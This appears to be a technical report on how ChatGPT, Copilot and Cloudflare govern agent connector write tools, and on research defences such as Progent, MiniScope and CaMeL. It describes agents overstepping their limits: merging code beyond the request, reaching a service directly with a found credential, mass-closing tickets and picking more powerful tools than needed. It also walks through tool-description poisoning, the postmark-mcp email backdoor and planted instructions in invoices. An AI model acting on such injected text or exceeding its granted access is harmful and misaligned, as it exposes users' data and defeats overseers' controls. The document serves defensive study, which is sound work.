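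Employees can't create that situation from an approval prompt. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, members of a managed workspace (a company's shared ChatGPT account) aren't offered a lasting "Always allow" option, though they may be able to approve future low-risk actions for a connected account. That approval covers a category of actions rather than one named tool, so it could include tools the publisher hasn't written yet. OpenAI lists deleting a record among the actions that may need extra review, so `delete_page` would probably still trigger a prompt, but a new tool for tagging pages might not.

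These permissions apply to ordinary conversations. Workspace Agents, which employees build for repeated tasks, have their own settings, and the person who builds an agent chooses when it asks for approval.

### Business and Enterprise defaults

Apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business. New Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set of apps, and apps added later generally stay off until an administrator enables them. Enterprise was stricter in July 2026, when every app started disabled, according to the Malay-language edition of the same help page, OpenAI's *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*. The three choices for actions added later were also harder to find then, because they appeared only after an administrator selected "Custom" control of the app's current actions.

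OpenAI moved its actions for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into its existing Google Drive app and stopped listing the three separate apps. It switched the added actions off for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces but on for Business workspaces. Google may also require the company's Google administrator to authorise new scopes before anyone can use the actions. At a Business customer, that request could be the first time anyone is asked about the change.

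### A frozen list for custom servers

ChatGPT treats a server that a company connects itself more strictly. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and their inputs, which works like this:

1. An administrator tests the server and publishes it to the workspace. ChatGPT saves the tool list as it stands.
2. The publisher adds `delete_page`. ChatGPT keeps using the saved list, so the model doesn't receive the new tool.
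3. The administrator presses "Refresh". ChatGPT fetches the current list, leaves new actions off and shows edits to existing ones as a diff, a comparison of the old and new text.
4. The administrator enables the wanted actions and publishes the update.

OpenAI describes choosing individual actions as a control for Enterprise and Edu. A Business administrator can also refresh the list of actions, but may have to accept the whole new version.

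Calls to an existing tool can fail if the publisher changes it in a way that is incompatible with the definition saved in the snapshot. ChatGPT doesn't alert the administrator, and the error message doesn't mention an update, so a company may learn about a new version from an employee whose task has stopped working. A fix for a badly worded definition also doesn't take effect until the snapshot is refreshed. Small compatible changes, such as a new optional input, may cause no errors.

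### How Copilot's connectors gained write access

Microsoft calls a connector "federated" if it fetches data live from another service through MCP, without copying it into Microsoft 365. These connectors were still in preview in April 2026, and Microsoft's *Connectors overview* described them as read-only. Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview* listed nine services, including Notion, HubSpot and Google Calendar. The connectors were on by default, but administrators had seven days to review a new one before employees could use it.

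According to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Federated Connectors Write and Delete Data*, Microsoft gave notice on 21 September that customers would receive write actions during October without having to do anything. On 9 November, Microsoft's *Turn Copilot insights into action with connector write capabilities* announced general availability in Copilot Chat and Cowork, Copilot's mode for longer tasks. The feature then appeared in the 1 December release notes, which cover updates since 17 November. An administrator who followed only the release notes could have learned about it weeks after employees had it.

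As Microsoft described it in April, the seven-day review began when a connector first appeared, so a company that had accepted Notion as a read-only source would have had no new review period when Notion's write tools arrived. Microsoft still keeps one agent, Researcher, read-only, so employees can't use a connector to write there.

Some users may have granted write access before Copilot had any tools that used it. In August, pclark, a user of the customer-service software Front, reported that the sign-in screen had requested both read and write access although Copilot offered only Front's read tools. If other services did the same, the new write tools may have worked for their users without another sign-in.

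Around the same time, Microsoft retired a command-line switch that administrators could use to turn off all federated connectors, including future ones. *Manage Copilot connectors (Global setting) from Agent 365*, the IT company itelio's copy of Microsoft's notice, advised administrators to move to a new setting before 25 August and check it before 5 October. The write tools began to arrive around 5 October, so companies that had relied on the old switch had good reason to check the new setting.

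### What the approval card covers

Before Copilot creates, updates or deletes something through a connector, it shows a card with the tool, the connector and the details it will send. The user has four choices:

| Choice | What happens with `delete_page` |
|---|---|
| Allow once | Copilot makes this call and asks again next time |
| Allow for conversation | Copilot stops asking about this tool until the conversation ends |
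| Always allow | Copilot stops asking until the user resets the choice or the publisher changes the tool |
| Cancel | Copilot doesn't make the call |

Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about whether the confirmation card always appears. Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026), an article from a security news site, compared them on 3 December. According to the release note, each action requires explicit confirmation, but according to the documentation, a user can turn off the prompt for individual tools. Microsoft's November announcement matches the documentation, stating that "Always allow" removes the confirmation step for later uses of a tool. Companies should therefore plan for write actions that run without confirmation.

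When a publisher changes a tool that the user has set to "Always allow", Copilot returns it to "Needs approval", because the user approved an earlier version. For example, a user may have chosen "Always allow" for `update_page` with spelling corrections in mind. If the publisher later adds an option that archives the page, the user hasn't considered that risk. New write tools also start at "Needs approval", so always allowing `update_page` doesn't also allow `delete_page`.

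Resets could be frequent, since Liu and colleagues found that developers often modify existing tools. Many of those edits are presumably harmless, but each one triggers another approval prompt, which users may accept carelessly.

Read tools are set to "Always allow" from the start, so the reset protects users from a changed write tool only if Copilot classifies it as a write tool.

Microsoft limits "Always allow" more strictly for its own services than for third-party tools. When Cowork sends an email or posts in Teams, the permission lasts only for the current conversation (Heil, 2026, *Copilot Cowork Governance*). For a Notion or Jira tool, it can last for months.

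That difference matters most when nobody is present. Cowork can run tasks on a schedule or when an email or Teams message arrives. These tasks need the user's approval at the time they change a shared system, unless the user authorised the change in advance or gave a connector's tool standing approval and stayed signed in. In those cases, an outsider's email could start a task that reads the email and edits the company's notes without asking for approval, so instructions planted in the email could easily influence those edits.

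### What Copilot administrators can switch off

Administrators can block all connectors from outside publishers, limit which employees may use connectors, or turn off a single connector. Blocking all outside connectors also blocks those publishers' agents and plugins, which could disrupt other work. Administrators can then enable the individual connectors the company needs.

No single switch makes all connectors read-only while keeping them available, because write tools come with the connector. KBY Technologies' own list of controls includes blocking individual tools on a separate page of the admin centre, so its conclusion that the only remaining limits are the user's card and the user's permissions in the other service is slightly too strong. An administrator should be able to use that page to block `delete_page` while leaving `get_page` on, but only after someone has noticed the new tool,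 and `delete_page` can be in use before then.

Noticing an added tool takes some effort. Microsoft is adding a view of each connector's tools to the admin centre, with labels for reading, writing and deleting, but its documentation still marks the view "Coming soon" and says some connectors won't have it. The list also depends on the account the administrator signs in with, so an administrator who can't delete pages in the notes service might not see `delete_page`, even though a colleague with more rights does.

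Heil, an outside expert in Microsoft's MVP programme, found no documented way for a Copilot administrator to require approval for every write or to remove the "Always allow" button. ChatGPT's workspace controls are stronger in this respect. Copilot acts with the user's own rights in Notion, Jira and the notes service, so an administrator who wants to be certain of preventing unapproved writes has to restrict employees' accounts in those services, which also limits what employees can do there by hand.

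### Tools that arrive without republishing

Microsoft's *Dynamic Tool Discovery for Declarative Agents and Federated Copilot Connectors* (2026), a roadmap entry from 13 May, describes a plan to get new tools to users faster. It covers declarative agents, which are versions of Copilot that a developer sets up with particular instructions and tools. Before this change, an agent used the tool list saved when its developer published it. Under the plan, a developer can add, change or retire tools on the server without republishing the agent, and users get the new list immediately. Microsoft scheduled this for June, with connectors to follow.

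Copilot fetches the tool list from the MCP server when the agent runs, so the saved list no longer determines what the agent can do, according to a copy of Microsoft's notice in itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*. The first wave covers agents that Microsoft publishes. In its current connector documentation, Microsoft already tells administrators that publishers may add or change tools.

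This is almost the opposite of ChatGPT's frozen list. Its advantages are that users don't get errors from outdated definitions and a publisher can withdraw a dangerous tool from every customer at once. With a frozen list, a withdrawn tool stays visible to the model until an administrator refreshes the list, although calls to it should fail. The drawback is the loss of the republishing step, which gave someone a chance to look at new tools before users had them. Microsoft promises administrators audit and governance controls, but an audit log helps mostly after a tool has run.

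A publisher can also add deletion without adding a tool, as GitHub did when it merged several operations into one. The hosts handle such changes differently:

| What the publisher does | Ready-made ChatGPT app | Custom server in ChatGPT | Copilot connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds `delete_page` | Follows the administrator's choice for new actions | Stays out until an administrator refreshes the list | Becomes available, but asks first |
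| Adds a delete option to `update_page` | Probably takes effect, since the action isn't new | The model isn't told of the option until a refresh | Returns to "Needs approval" |
| Changes the server's code so that saving an empty page deletes it | Takes effect | Takes effect | Takes effect, with any standing approval intact |

In the second row, Copilot's reset gives better protection than a ready-made app whose administrator has reviewed only new actions. In the third row, the tool's name, description and inputs stay the same, so the host has no change to detect.

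### A changed description and a changed program

Some publishers change a tool to attack its users. Invariant Labs demonstrated one method in April 2025 with a server that offered a harmless "fact of the day" tool. After the user approved it, the server replaced the tool's description with one containing instructions for the model. The agent then used a separate, legitimate WhatsApp connector to send the user's message history to the attacker. The malicious tool didn't need access to WhatsApp, because its description was in the same context as the WhatsApp tools.

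A real case followed in September. The npm package `postmark-mcp` let agents send email through Postmark, an email-delivery service, although Postmark had not made the package. The security company Koi reported that the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. The developer removed it from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not affect copies already installed.

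The line was in the program, so the tool's description didn't have to change. An approval card would not have revealed it either. The card shows what the host is about to send to the server, such as the recipient, subject and text, and the package added the extra recipient afterwards. Even if a user had read every email carefully before approving it, the attacker would still have received them all.

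### Pinning and signing

A host can pin a tool definition without the publisher's cooperation by saving it at approval and comparing it with the current one before use. The host can save the full text, as ChatGPT does for custom servers, or a hash, which is a short code that changes if any character in the definition changes. If the definition has changed, the host blocks the tool or asks for approval again.

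Signing requires the publisher to produce a signature for the definition using a private key. The host then checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key issued this exact text, but not that the text is safe.

| Change | Pinned definition | Signed definition |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher improves a description | Stops for review | Passes |
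| The publisher plants instructions in a description | Stops for review | Passes |
| An attacker without the key plants instructions | Stops for review | Blocked |
| Anyone changes the code and leaves the definition alone | Passes | Passes |

Pinning would have flagged the fact-of-the-day server's changed description, though an administrator who accepts every diff would still have approved it. Signing would not have caught the change, because the same publisher could sign both descriptions. However, signing lets honest updates through without a prompt, which makes it more practical for a company with hundreds of tools. A host can combine the two by requiring a valid signature for every update and fresh approval when a write tool changes.

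A signature on a definition doesn't prove who runs the server. After a takeover of the kind Kraishan's registry data can't rule out, an attacker could copy the old signed definitions word for word and run different code behind them.

Neither method would have stopped `postmark-mcp`. Pinning the package itself would have helped, because a user who stayed on version 1.0.15 would never have run the extra line. The user would still have had to inspect 1.0.16 before upgrading, and one added line is easy to overlook. For a remote server, the user has no package to pin. The publisher can replace the code at any time without changing the address or tools visible to the host.

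Tests of a tool's behaviour, like those by Chen and colleagues, can catch some changes of this kind. But the agent using `postmark-mcp` could have received the same "email sent" message before and after the attack, and a test that checked only responses would then have missed the change. Allowing the server to connect only to Postmark would not have stopped the attack either, because the blind copies went out through Postmark. Comparing Postmark's own record of sent mail with what the agent asked to send should have revealed the extra recipient.

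Narrow permissions on the platform protect the notes better than they protect the email. If the token can't delete pages, altered code behind `update_page` can't use it to delete them, although it could still erase their text. The attacker needed only permission to send email, which an email tool must have.

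## Cloudflare's checks on internal write tools

Cloudflare runs its own internal MCP servers, so it could put a check in front of each tool's code instead of relying on the host to ask for approval. Its staff reach the servers through an internal portal, a single address that passes each call to the right server. In April 2026, the portal connected 13 servers with at least 182 tools, according to *The AI engineering stack we built internally* by Thakur, Roe-Meschke and Bhatia. By August, it connected 27 servers.

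Roe-Meschke and Johnson write in *WriteGuard* that all of these servers began as read-only. Staff in engineering, product, design, sales and customer success then asked for tools that could make changes. Cloudflare's *Scaling MCP adoption* (2026) includes sample code that updates a Jira ticket, so some write tools may have existed by April. The company's template for new servers already blocked writes by default.

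About 3,700 of Cloudflare's 6,100 employees were using AI coding tools by then. The company didn't want to depend on each of them to configure every agent correctly or watch every call. It also decided not to rely on prompts in the host, because hosts handle them differently and users can turn them off.

### Tiers, labels and a log

Cloudflare built a layer of checks called WriteGuard before it widened write access. The checks run on the server, so a user can't avoid them by switching hosts. For each tool, Cloudflare sets a risk tier, an on-off switch and a format for labelling what the agent writes.

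| Risk tier | Cloudflare's examples |
|---|---|
| Read only | Searching issues, reading a proposed code change |
| Minimal impact | Reacting to a post, following an issue, clearing a notification |
| Contained write | Commenting, proposing a code change, editing a field of an issue |
| Critical | Merging a code change, deploying to production, deleting records in bulk |

WriteGuard enforces these settings, whereas a hint in a tool's definition only informs the host. But someone still has to choose the right tier. Cloudflare's sample configuration classes sending an email as a contained write, like adding a comment to an issue. That may suit a note to a colleague, but a company might reasonably treat an email to a customer as critical.

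WriteGuard adds the label as text in what the agent writes, such as a comment or the body of an email. Colleagues can see it, unlike the hidden header that Claude's Microsoft 365 connector puts on emails.

The central audit log covers every server and records each call's server, tool, risk tier, user, host application, duration and outcome (succeeded, failed or blocked). WriteGuard removes values it classifies as secret or sensitive. It sends log entries separately so that the agent doesn't have to wait, but an entry could be lost after the action has happened. Roe-Meschke and Johnson list delivery guarantees for log entries among the questions they want to settle with customers.

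### Three calls to GitLab

GitLab is a code-hosting site like GitHub, and its merge requests are the equivalent of pull requests. Roe-Meschke and Johnson follow three calls to Cloudflare's GitLab server:

1. An engineer asks for a summary of a merge request, and the agent calls `get_merge_request`. The tool is read-only, so WriteGuard passes the call through unchanged.
2. The engineer asks the agent to leave comments, and it calls `create_mr_note`. WriteGuard adds a label to the comment, lets the tool run and records the call.
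3. The engineer asks for help reviewing a merge request, but the agent goes further and calls `merge_mr`. Cloudflare has classed this tool as critical and switched it off. WriteGuard blocks the call before the tool's code runs and records the attempt.

Cloudflare wants a person to perform merges because a merge usually starts a deployment. The engineer can still merge the change in GitLab. WriteGuard, as described, has no equivalent of Claude's "Needs approval" setting, so the engineer can't authorize the agent to perform a single merge. This also prevents anyone from approving a bad merge by clicking through a prompt without reading it.

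The block applies only to calls that reach WriteGuard. An agent that found a GitLab access token with permission to merge could contact GitLab directly, much as the PocketOS agent contacted Railway.

### Whether agents should have their own accounts

At Cloudflare, an agent acts with the permissions of the employee who uses it. Roe-Meschke and Johnson write that the company did not create separate agent accounts because it would then have a second set of permissions to manage, and it would be less clear who was responsible for an agent's actions.

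GitLab or Jira receives the employee's credentials with nothing to identify the agent. WriteGuard therefore adds details of the host application and session, so the audit log can attribute each action to a specific agent session and the person it was working for.

The main argument for giving agents separate accounts is that an employee often has permissions the agent doesn't need. A senior engineer may be able to deploy software, query a sensitive database and revoke a colleague's access. Gerstenhaber and Johnson point out in *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it* that companies granted such permissions on the assumption that the holder would use human judgement and work at human speed, though they don't call for separate accounts. If an agent had an account without permission to merge, GitLab would refuse a merge under that account even if the agent bypassed WriteGuard.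 The company could also suspend the agent's account without locking out the engineer.

Cloudflare supports separate identities in the portals it sells. Its June notice, *Service token support for MCP server portals* (2026), explains that an autonomous agent can connect with a service token, a credential that belongs to a program instead of a person. This suits an agent that runs at night, when nobody is there to sign in.

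But the separation ends at the portal, which uses a stored "admin credential" to reach the server behind it for every call from such an agent. Several agents could therefore appear to GitLab as the same user, possibly with more permissions than any of them needs. The credential can belong to any account on the server, according to Cloudflare's documentation, *MCP server portals*, so a company can limit the damage by choosing an account with few permissions.

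A company can also give an agent less access than the employee has while keeping it clear who is responsible for the agent. In September, Cloudflare's *Give every teammate and agent the right level of access* (2026) introduced narrower roles for Workers, its service for running code, so an agent can get only the access it needs to debug, deploy or monitor. For an agent that helps someone at their desk, an access token tied to that person but without permission to merge would combine the main advantages of both approaches. The case for a separate account is stronger when an agent works unattended for a whole team, because no single employee's permissions fit the job.

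Session details are also less reliable than a login. Cloudflare's documentation warns that the host application controls the name a portal passes on to servers, so servers shouldn't use it to decide access. If WriteGuard gets the name the same way, the log could show the wrong program, although the employee's identity would still come from a verified login.

### Thousands of closed tickets

Roe-Meschke and Johnson begin their post with an imagined accident. An engineer, Joe, has several background agents running in three sessions. At noon, bug tickets start closing under Joe's name, and by 4 p.m. thousands have closed. Colleagues need half an hour to find the agent responsible, which was doing a clean-up task with an overly broad prompt. Joe was also closing tickets by hand that afternoon, so they can't easily tell which tickets to reopen.

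WriteGuard would make the clean-up easier. The audit log should show which session made the calls, and tickets that Joe closed by hand wouldn't appear in it. The published list of log fields doesn't include ticket numbers, so colleagues might have to compare the log with the ticketing system's history. Labels might not help much, because WriteGuard puts them in a text field and an agent can close a ticket by changing only its status.

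But WriteGuard as described would not stop the closures. Closing a ticket normally means updating an issue field, which is a contained write, so WriteGuard would allow and record every call. Cloudflare could prevent the accident by switching off the tool, but then agents couldn't close any tickets. Someone watching the audit dashboard might notice the surge before 4 p.m., though Roe-Meschke and Johnson describe no automatic alert.

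### What a limit on quantity would add

A tier set for each tool reflects the likely harm from one call. Every call to close a ticket therefore has the same tier, even though closing one by mistake is a nuisance and closing thousands can disrupt a whole company. Cloudflare puts bulk deletion tools in the critical tier, but an agent could do the same damage by repeatedly calling a tool that deletes one record at a time.

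Email has the same problem. Roe-Meschke and Johnson give the example of an agent sending hundreds of replies to customers, an accident more destructive than Joe's. If each reply went through an email tool in the contained-write tier, WriteGuard would label and log all of them without stopping any.

Suppose Joe's agent closes 1,000 tickets an hour from noon to 4 p.m.:

| Control | Tickets closed by 4 p.m. |
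|---|---|
| Tier, label and log | 4,000 |
| Rate limit of 30 an hour | 120 |
| Volume limit of 30, then a person must approve more | 30 |

A rate limit mainly gives people time to notice a problem. If nobody was watching from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, an agent limited to 30 closures an hour could still close 1,920 tickets. A volume limit would stop the agent after 30 closures, which would take it less than two minutes.

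Either limit would also interrupt useful work. If Joe really wanted to close 500 old tickets, the agent would need permission to continue. It could present the remaining tickets as one list for Joe to approve.

The limit should cover all of a user's sessions together. If it applied to each session separately, Joe's three sessions could close 90 tickets between them. When a tool can change many records at once, the limit should count records instead of calls. Cloudflare's portals also let agents call tools from code, and if the limit counted each run of a program as one action, a single run could close 1,000 tickets.

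Servers can enforce such limits. Gerstenhaber and Johnson list rate limits among the checks a server can make before a tool runs, and note that logging afterwards can't prevent harm. The July 2026 version of MCP also puts the tool's name in a header of each request, so network equipment can identify which tool an agent is calling without reading the rest of the message. Meta already limits agents to creating 15 apps a day.

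Cloudflare's descriptions of WriteGuard include no limit of either kind. Cloudflare's portals count tool calls by day or month, and since 28 October administrators have been able to count successful calls and errors separately (Cloudflare, 2026). Administrators could use these counts to spot an unusually busy server, but the counts don't stop an agent.

### The beta and the evidence

WriteGuard was in private beta in August, as InfoQ's *Cloudflare WriteGuard Brings Fine-Grained Security Controls for MCP Servers* (2026) also reported. Cloudflare's undated sign-up page, *Give agents write access. Keep control*, describes a closed beta that the company will open to more customers over the next few months.

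The portals became generally available on 24 September. *Cloudflare's MCP portals go GA, and its own record is already agent-native* (2026) lists the additions since their beta, and WriteGuard is not among them. The portal documentation updated on 12 October does not include it either, so most customers probably still can't use it.

The evidence for WriteGuard is Cloudflare's own account of a product it plans to offer customers. The company calls it "battle-tested" but doesn't give incident rates from before or after it introduced the checks, the number of calls WriteGuard has blocked, or how many of those calls were legitimate. The design shows which actions Cloudflare can block, but no public data measure how much harm it has prevented.

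Customers outside the beta can already get some of WriteGuard's protection. WriteGuard keeps write tools off until someone allows them, including tools that a server's publisher adds later. By default, an ordinary portal checks most servers for new tools about every two hours and turns them on automatically. An administrator can change this by setting `default_disabled` to `true` and listing the tools that staff may use. New tools then stay hidden, whether they read or write.

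An employee may still be able to bypass the portal by connecting directly to a server's address. Cloudflare advises companies to prevent this by making the server itself require a login through Access, Cloudflare's sign-in service.

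## Experiments in granting agents only the access a task needs

Cloudflare's risk tiers stay the same whatever an employee asks an agent to do, so an agent that only has to summarise a code change can also comment on it. Researchers have tried setting an agent's permissions separately for each request, so that it can write only when the request requires it.

### Measuring excess access

Excess access consists of the permissions an agent holds that its task doesn't need. If *G* is the set of permissions granted and *N* the set needed, the excess is *G* \ *N*.

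Suppose a user asks an agent to "summarise this week's invoices" through a mail connector with three tools:

| Tool | Granted | Needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_mail` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `send_mail` | Yes | No | Yes |
| `delete_mail` | Yes | No | Yes |

The task needs only one mailbox search, so two of the three permissions are unnecessary. An instruction planted in an invoice could exploit either of them.

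Even then, the agent would have more access than it needs, because `search_mail` can read years of private mail and the task needs only one week of invoices. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines least privilege at several levels, including which tools the agent sees, which inputs it may give them and how much data they return. An OAuth scope can permit an operation such as a bank transfer, but *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that even the narrowest scope cannot express a limit that depends on the task, such as "only the amount on this invoice".

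Finding out what a task needs is also hard. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes one permission at a time from those that a coding project's rule files request, then runs the task again. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission. This works for software that can be rebuilt many times in a sandbox, but not for actions like payments, where each repeat would move real money. The systems below have to estimate which permissions a task needs before the agent acts.

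### Progent: rules on tools and their inputs

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. It compares every call with a list of rules. For the invoice request, one rule could be enough:

```
allow search_mail when query == "invoice" and days <= 7
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so the agent can't send or delete anything. If an "allow" rule and a "forbid" rule both match a call, "forbid" wins. The rules change as the agent works:

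1. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text.
2. The agent proposes a call. Ordinary code either lets it run or returns an error that explains the refusal.
3. After the call, the model decides whether the rules may need to change. It receives the request and the call but not the result, which could contain planted instructions.
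4. If a change may be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes new rules.
5. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If not, Progent applies them. Otherwise they need approval.

Progent accepts new rules automatically only if the current rules already allow every call that the new ones would. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, even if planted text manipulates the model that writes the rules.

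The main test of Progent used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, Slack, travel and office tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert them. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the rules. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent on AgentDojo, it fell from 6.8% to 0.5%, though newer models have since replaced both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o.

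In those tests, Progent accepted every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the solver never stopped anything. The 1.0% therefore mainly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote rules. When a person reviewed the first rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. With rules fixed from the start, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Shi, He and colleagues give no figures for time or cost.

Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can make it look stronger than it is. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to keep rewriting the planted text based on which versions worked. Five defences had looked strong against the original attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks got past all of them except Progent.

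### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

A platform that enforces scopes can refuse whole classes of call, but it can't apply a rule about search terms. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates which scopes a request needs. Nobody has to write a policy for each task, because the platform's public documentation lists the scopes that authorise each function.

1. The agent draws up a plan of the calls it intends to make.
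2. MiniScope looks up which scopes would authorise each call.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the whole plan. A scope's cost is the number of functions it opens.
4. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks for them once, for the session or permanently.
5. A checker compares each call with the granted scopes and only then attaches the user's real credentials.

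The agent receives a session token that works only through the checker. It never holds the real credential, so it can't contact the platform directly, as the PocketOS agent did with its Railway credential.

The solver sets *x*ₛ to 1 for each scope *s* it selects and to 0 for the rest. It minimises the sum of cost(*s*) × *x*ₛ while requiring that each call in the plan be covered by at least one selected scope.

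Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access than choosing scopes for the whole plan. Suppose a plan has two calls. Scope A opens three functions and covers the first call, scope B opens four and covers the second, and scope C opens five and covers both. Choosing call by call gives A and B, which together may open seven functions, while the solver selects C. Such choices are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 functions can run under scopes from more than one branch of the hierarchy.

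If scope C allows deletion and scopes A and B only allow reading, most users would prefer A and B, even though together they cover seven functions and C covers five. Neither choice contains the other, so which one is "smaller" depends on how someone weighs the number of functions against the danger of deletion. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its best answer is unique. Zhu and colleagues let developers replace the cost measure, so a developer could assign a very high cost to any scope that deletes data.

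The team also used the solver to examine connectors in ChatGPT and Claude in 2025, and found six that requested more than their own tools required:

| Connector | Functions opened by the requested scopes | Functions opened by the smallest sufficient scopes | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 | 19 |
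| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 | 18 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 | 3 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested permission to change and delete data, although they advertised only read tools. The table compares the permissions a connector requested with those needed by all its tools together. A single request, such as summarising invoices, needs far less access, so the excess for that request is larger than the table shows.

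Zhu and colleagues then tested whether a language model could match the solver at choosing scopes, using invented requests for ten real applications. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest set of scopes for 70% to 83% of requests, and two open-weight models did so for 20% to 34%. When the commercial models made errors, they mostly chose more access than the request needed. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the time a request took. Having GPT-5 choose the scopes roughly quadrupled the time for requests that involved several applications, and cost about $0.06 each.

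The paper reports neither attack success nor task completion. It counts the system as secure if every call that runs stays within the access the user granted, and the checker ensures this. How much harm this prevents depends on what users agree to, and the experiments included no real users.

### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

Suppose the user adds a write action to the request: "Email Dana the total of this week's invoices." The agent now needs a scope for sending email, which covers any recipient. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also controls what data can reach the email. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's design, which uses two models and an interpreter.

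The first model receives only the user's request and writes a program, such as this one:

```python
mails = search_mail("invoice", days=7)
total = extract(mails, "sum of the amounts due")
dana = find_contact("Dana")
send_mail(to=dana.email, body=total)
```

The interpreter runs the program. For `extract`, it passes the emails to the second model, which has no tools. If an invoice contains a planted instruction, only the second model reads it. That model may return a wrong total, but it can't add a step to the program.

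The interpreter also labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy that checks the labels. A policy could require that a recipient's address come from the user's contacts. If the program had taken Dana's address from one of the emails, the interpreter would then refuse to send. The model writes the program, but people write the policies as Python functions. CaMeL's developers wrote a set for each group of tasks in AgentDojo.

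Much of CaMeL's protection comes from its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL with and without them. When the policies were off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent using the model MiMo-v2.5. No attack succeeded when they were on, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

Without policies, two further attacks succeeded because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The first model wrote a program that matched each instruction in the file to a tool and called it. Whoever wrote the file could therefore control the tools, which the separation of the two models was meant to prevent.

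CaMeL also requires more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended GPT-4o agent on a typical task. The increase can be much larger when an agent operates a computer screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), output on 17 such tasks grew from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, largely because the plan has to cover whatever the agent might find.

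Connector developers also have extra work. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's output format from its result, but CaMeL's first model writes the code to process that result before the tool has run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore had to add a description of the output format to every tool. Writing these descriptions once for a fixed tool set is a modest job, but developers would have to keep them current as they changed their tools.

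### Progent and CaMeL on the same models

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an early account of CaMeL, reporting that it stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests found a much larger loss in task performance. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) describe running CaMeL and CapLite in November on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small enough for local use. They tested each defence against 13,935 attacks.

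| | No defence | Progent | CaMeL | CapLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 16.7% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 59.4% | 43.8% | 24.9% | 28.1% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.2% | 40.6% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| Text tokens per task | 28,000 | 63,400 | 93,700 | 17,100 |

CaMeL prevented almost every attack, but agents using it failed more than half of the ordinary tasks that the undefended agents completed. Many of CaMeL's programs didn't run, and on IBM's Granite-4.2-8B this happened in 68% of cases. Agents using Progent failed about a quarter of the ordinary tasks, and at least one attack succeeded against them on 14 of the 15 models.

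With Progent, attacks succeeded 3.0% of the time on the smallest Qwen3 model and 14.2% of the time on the largest. The larger models followed planted instructions more often, and the rules they wrote did not offset this.

In CapLite, the team's own design, the model no longer writes the rules. Code sorts tools into read tools and write tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions. The model must commit to its write calls before it reads anything, and every recipient, amount or record number in those calls must appear in the user's request. If someone says "pay the Acme invoice", the amount is only in the invoice, so CapLite has to ask the user for it. The test counted such questions as failures, and they made up 8% to 12% of CapLite's failures on ordinary tasks.

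Xu and colleagues chose small models because CapLite is built for them. The leading commercial models write more reliable code, so CaMeL would probably lose fewer tasks with them. These models may also gain less from any of these defences, since the newest Claude models already resisted nearly every attack in the tests Anthropic commissioned.

A separate comparison in *SecureClaw* (2026) nevertheless found a similar gap between CaMeL and Progent. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 30% of ordinary tasks. Progent completed 61% of the tasks and let at least 20 attacks through. Both Progent figures are calculated from the differences the paper reports between its own system and Progent.

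### Whether agents choose more power than they need

All three approaches limit what an agent can do, but excess access would matter less if agents reliably chose the weakest tool that did the job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 544 invented scenarios. Each offers three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. In one, the agent has to change an employee's manager and can either use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, which skips the usual checks.

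Six of 11 models chose a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 2.6% and GPT-5.2 in 9.7%. Newer models have replaced both, but *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that a benchmark of ten more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also found substantial excess access.

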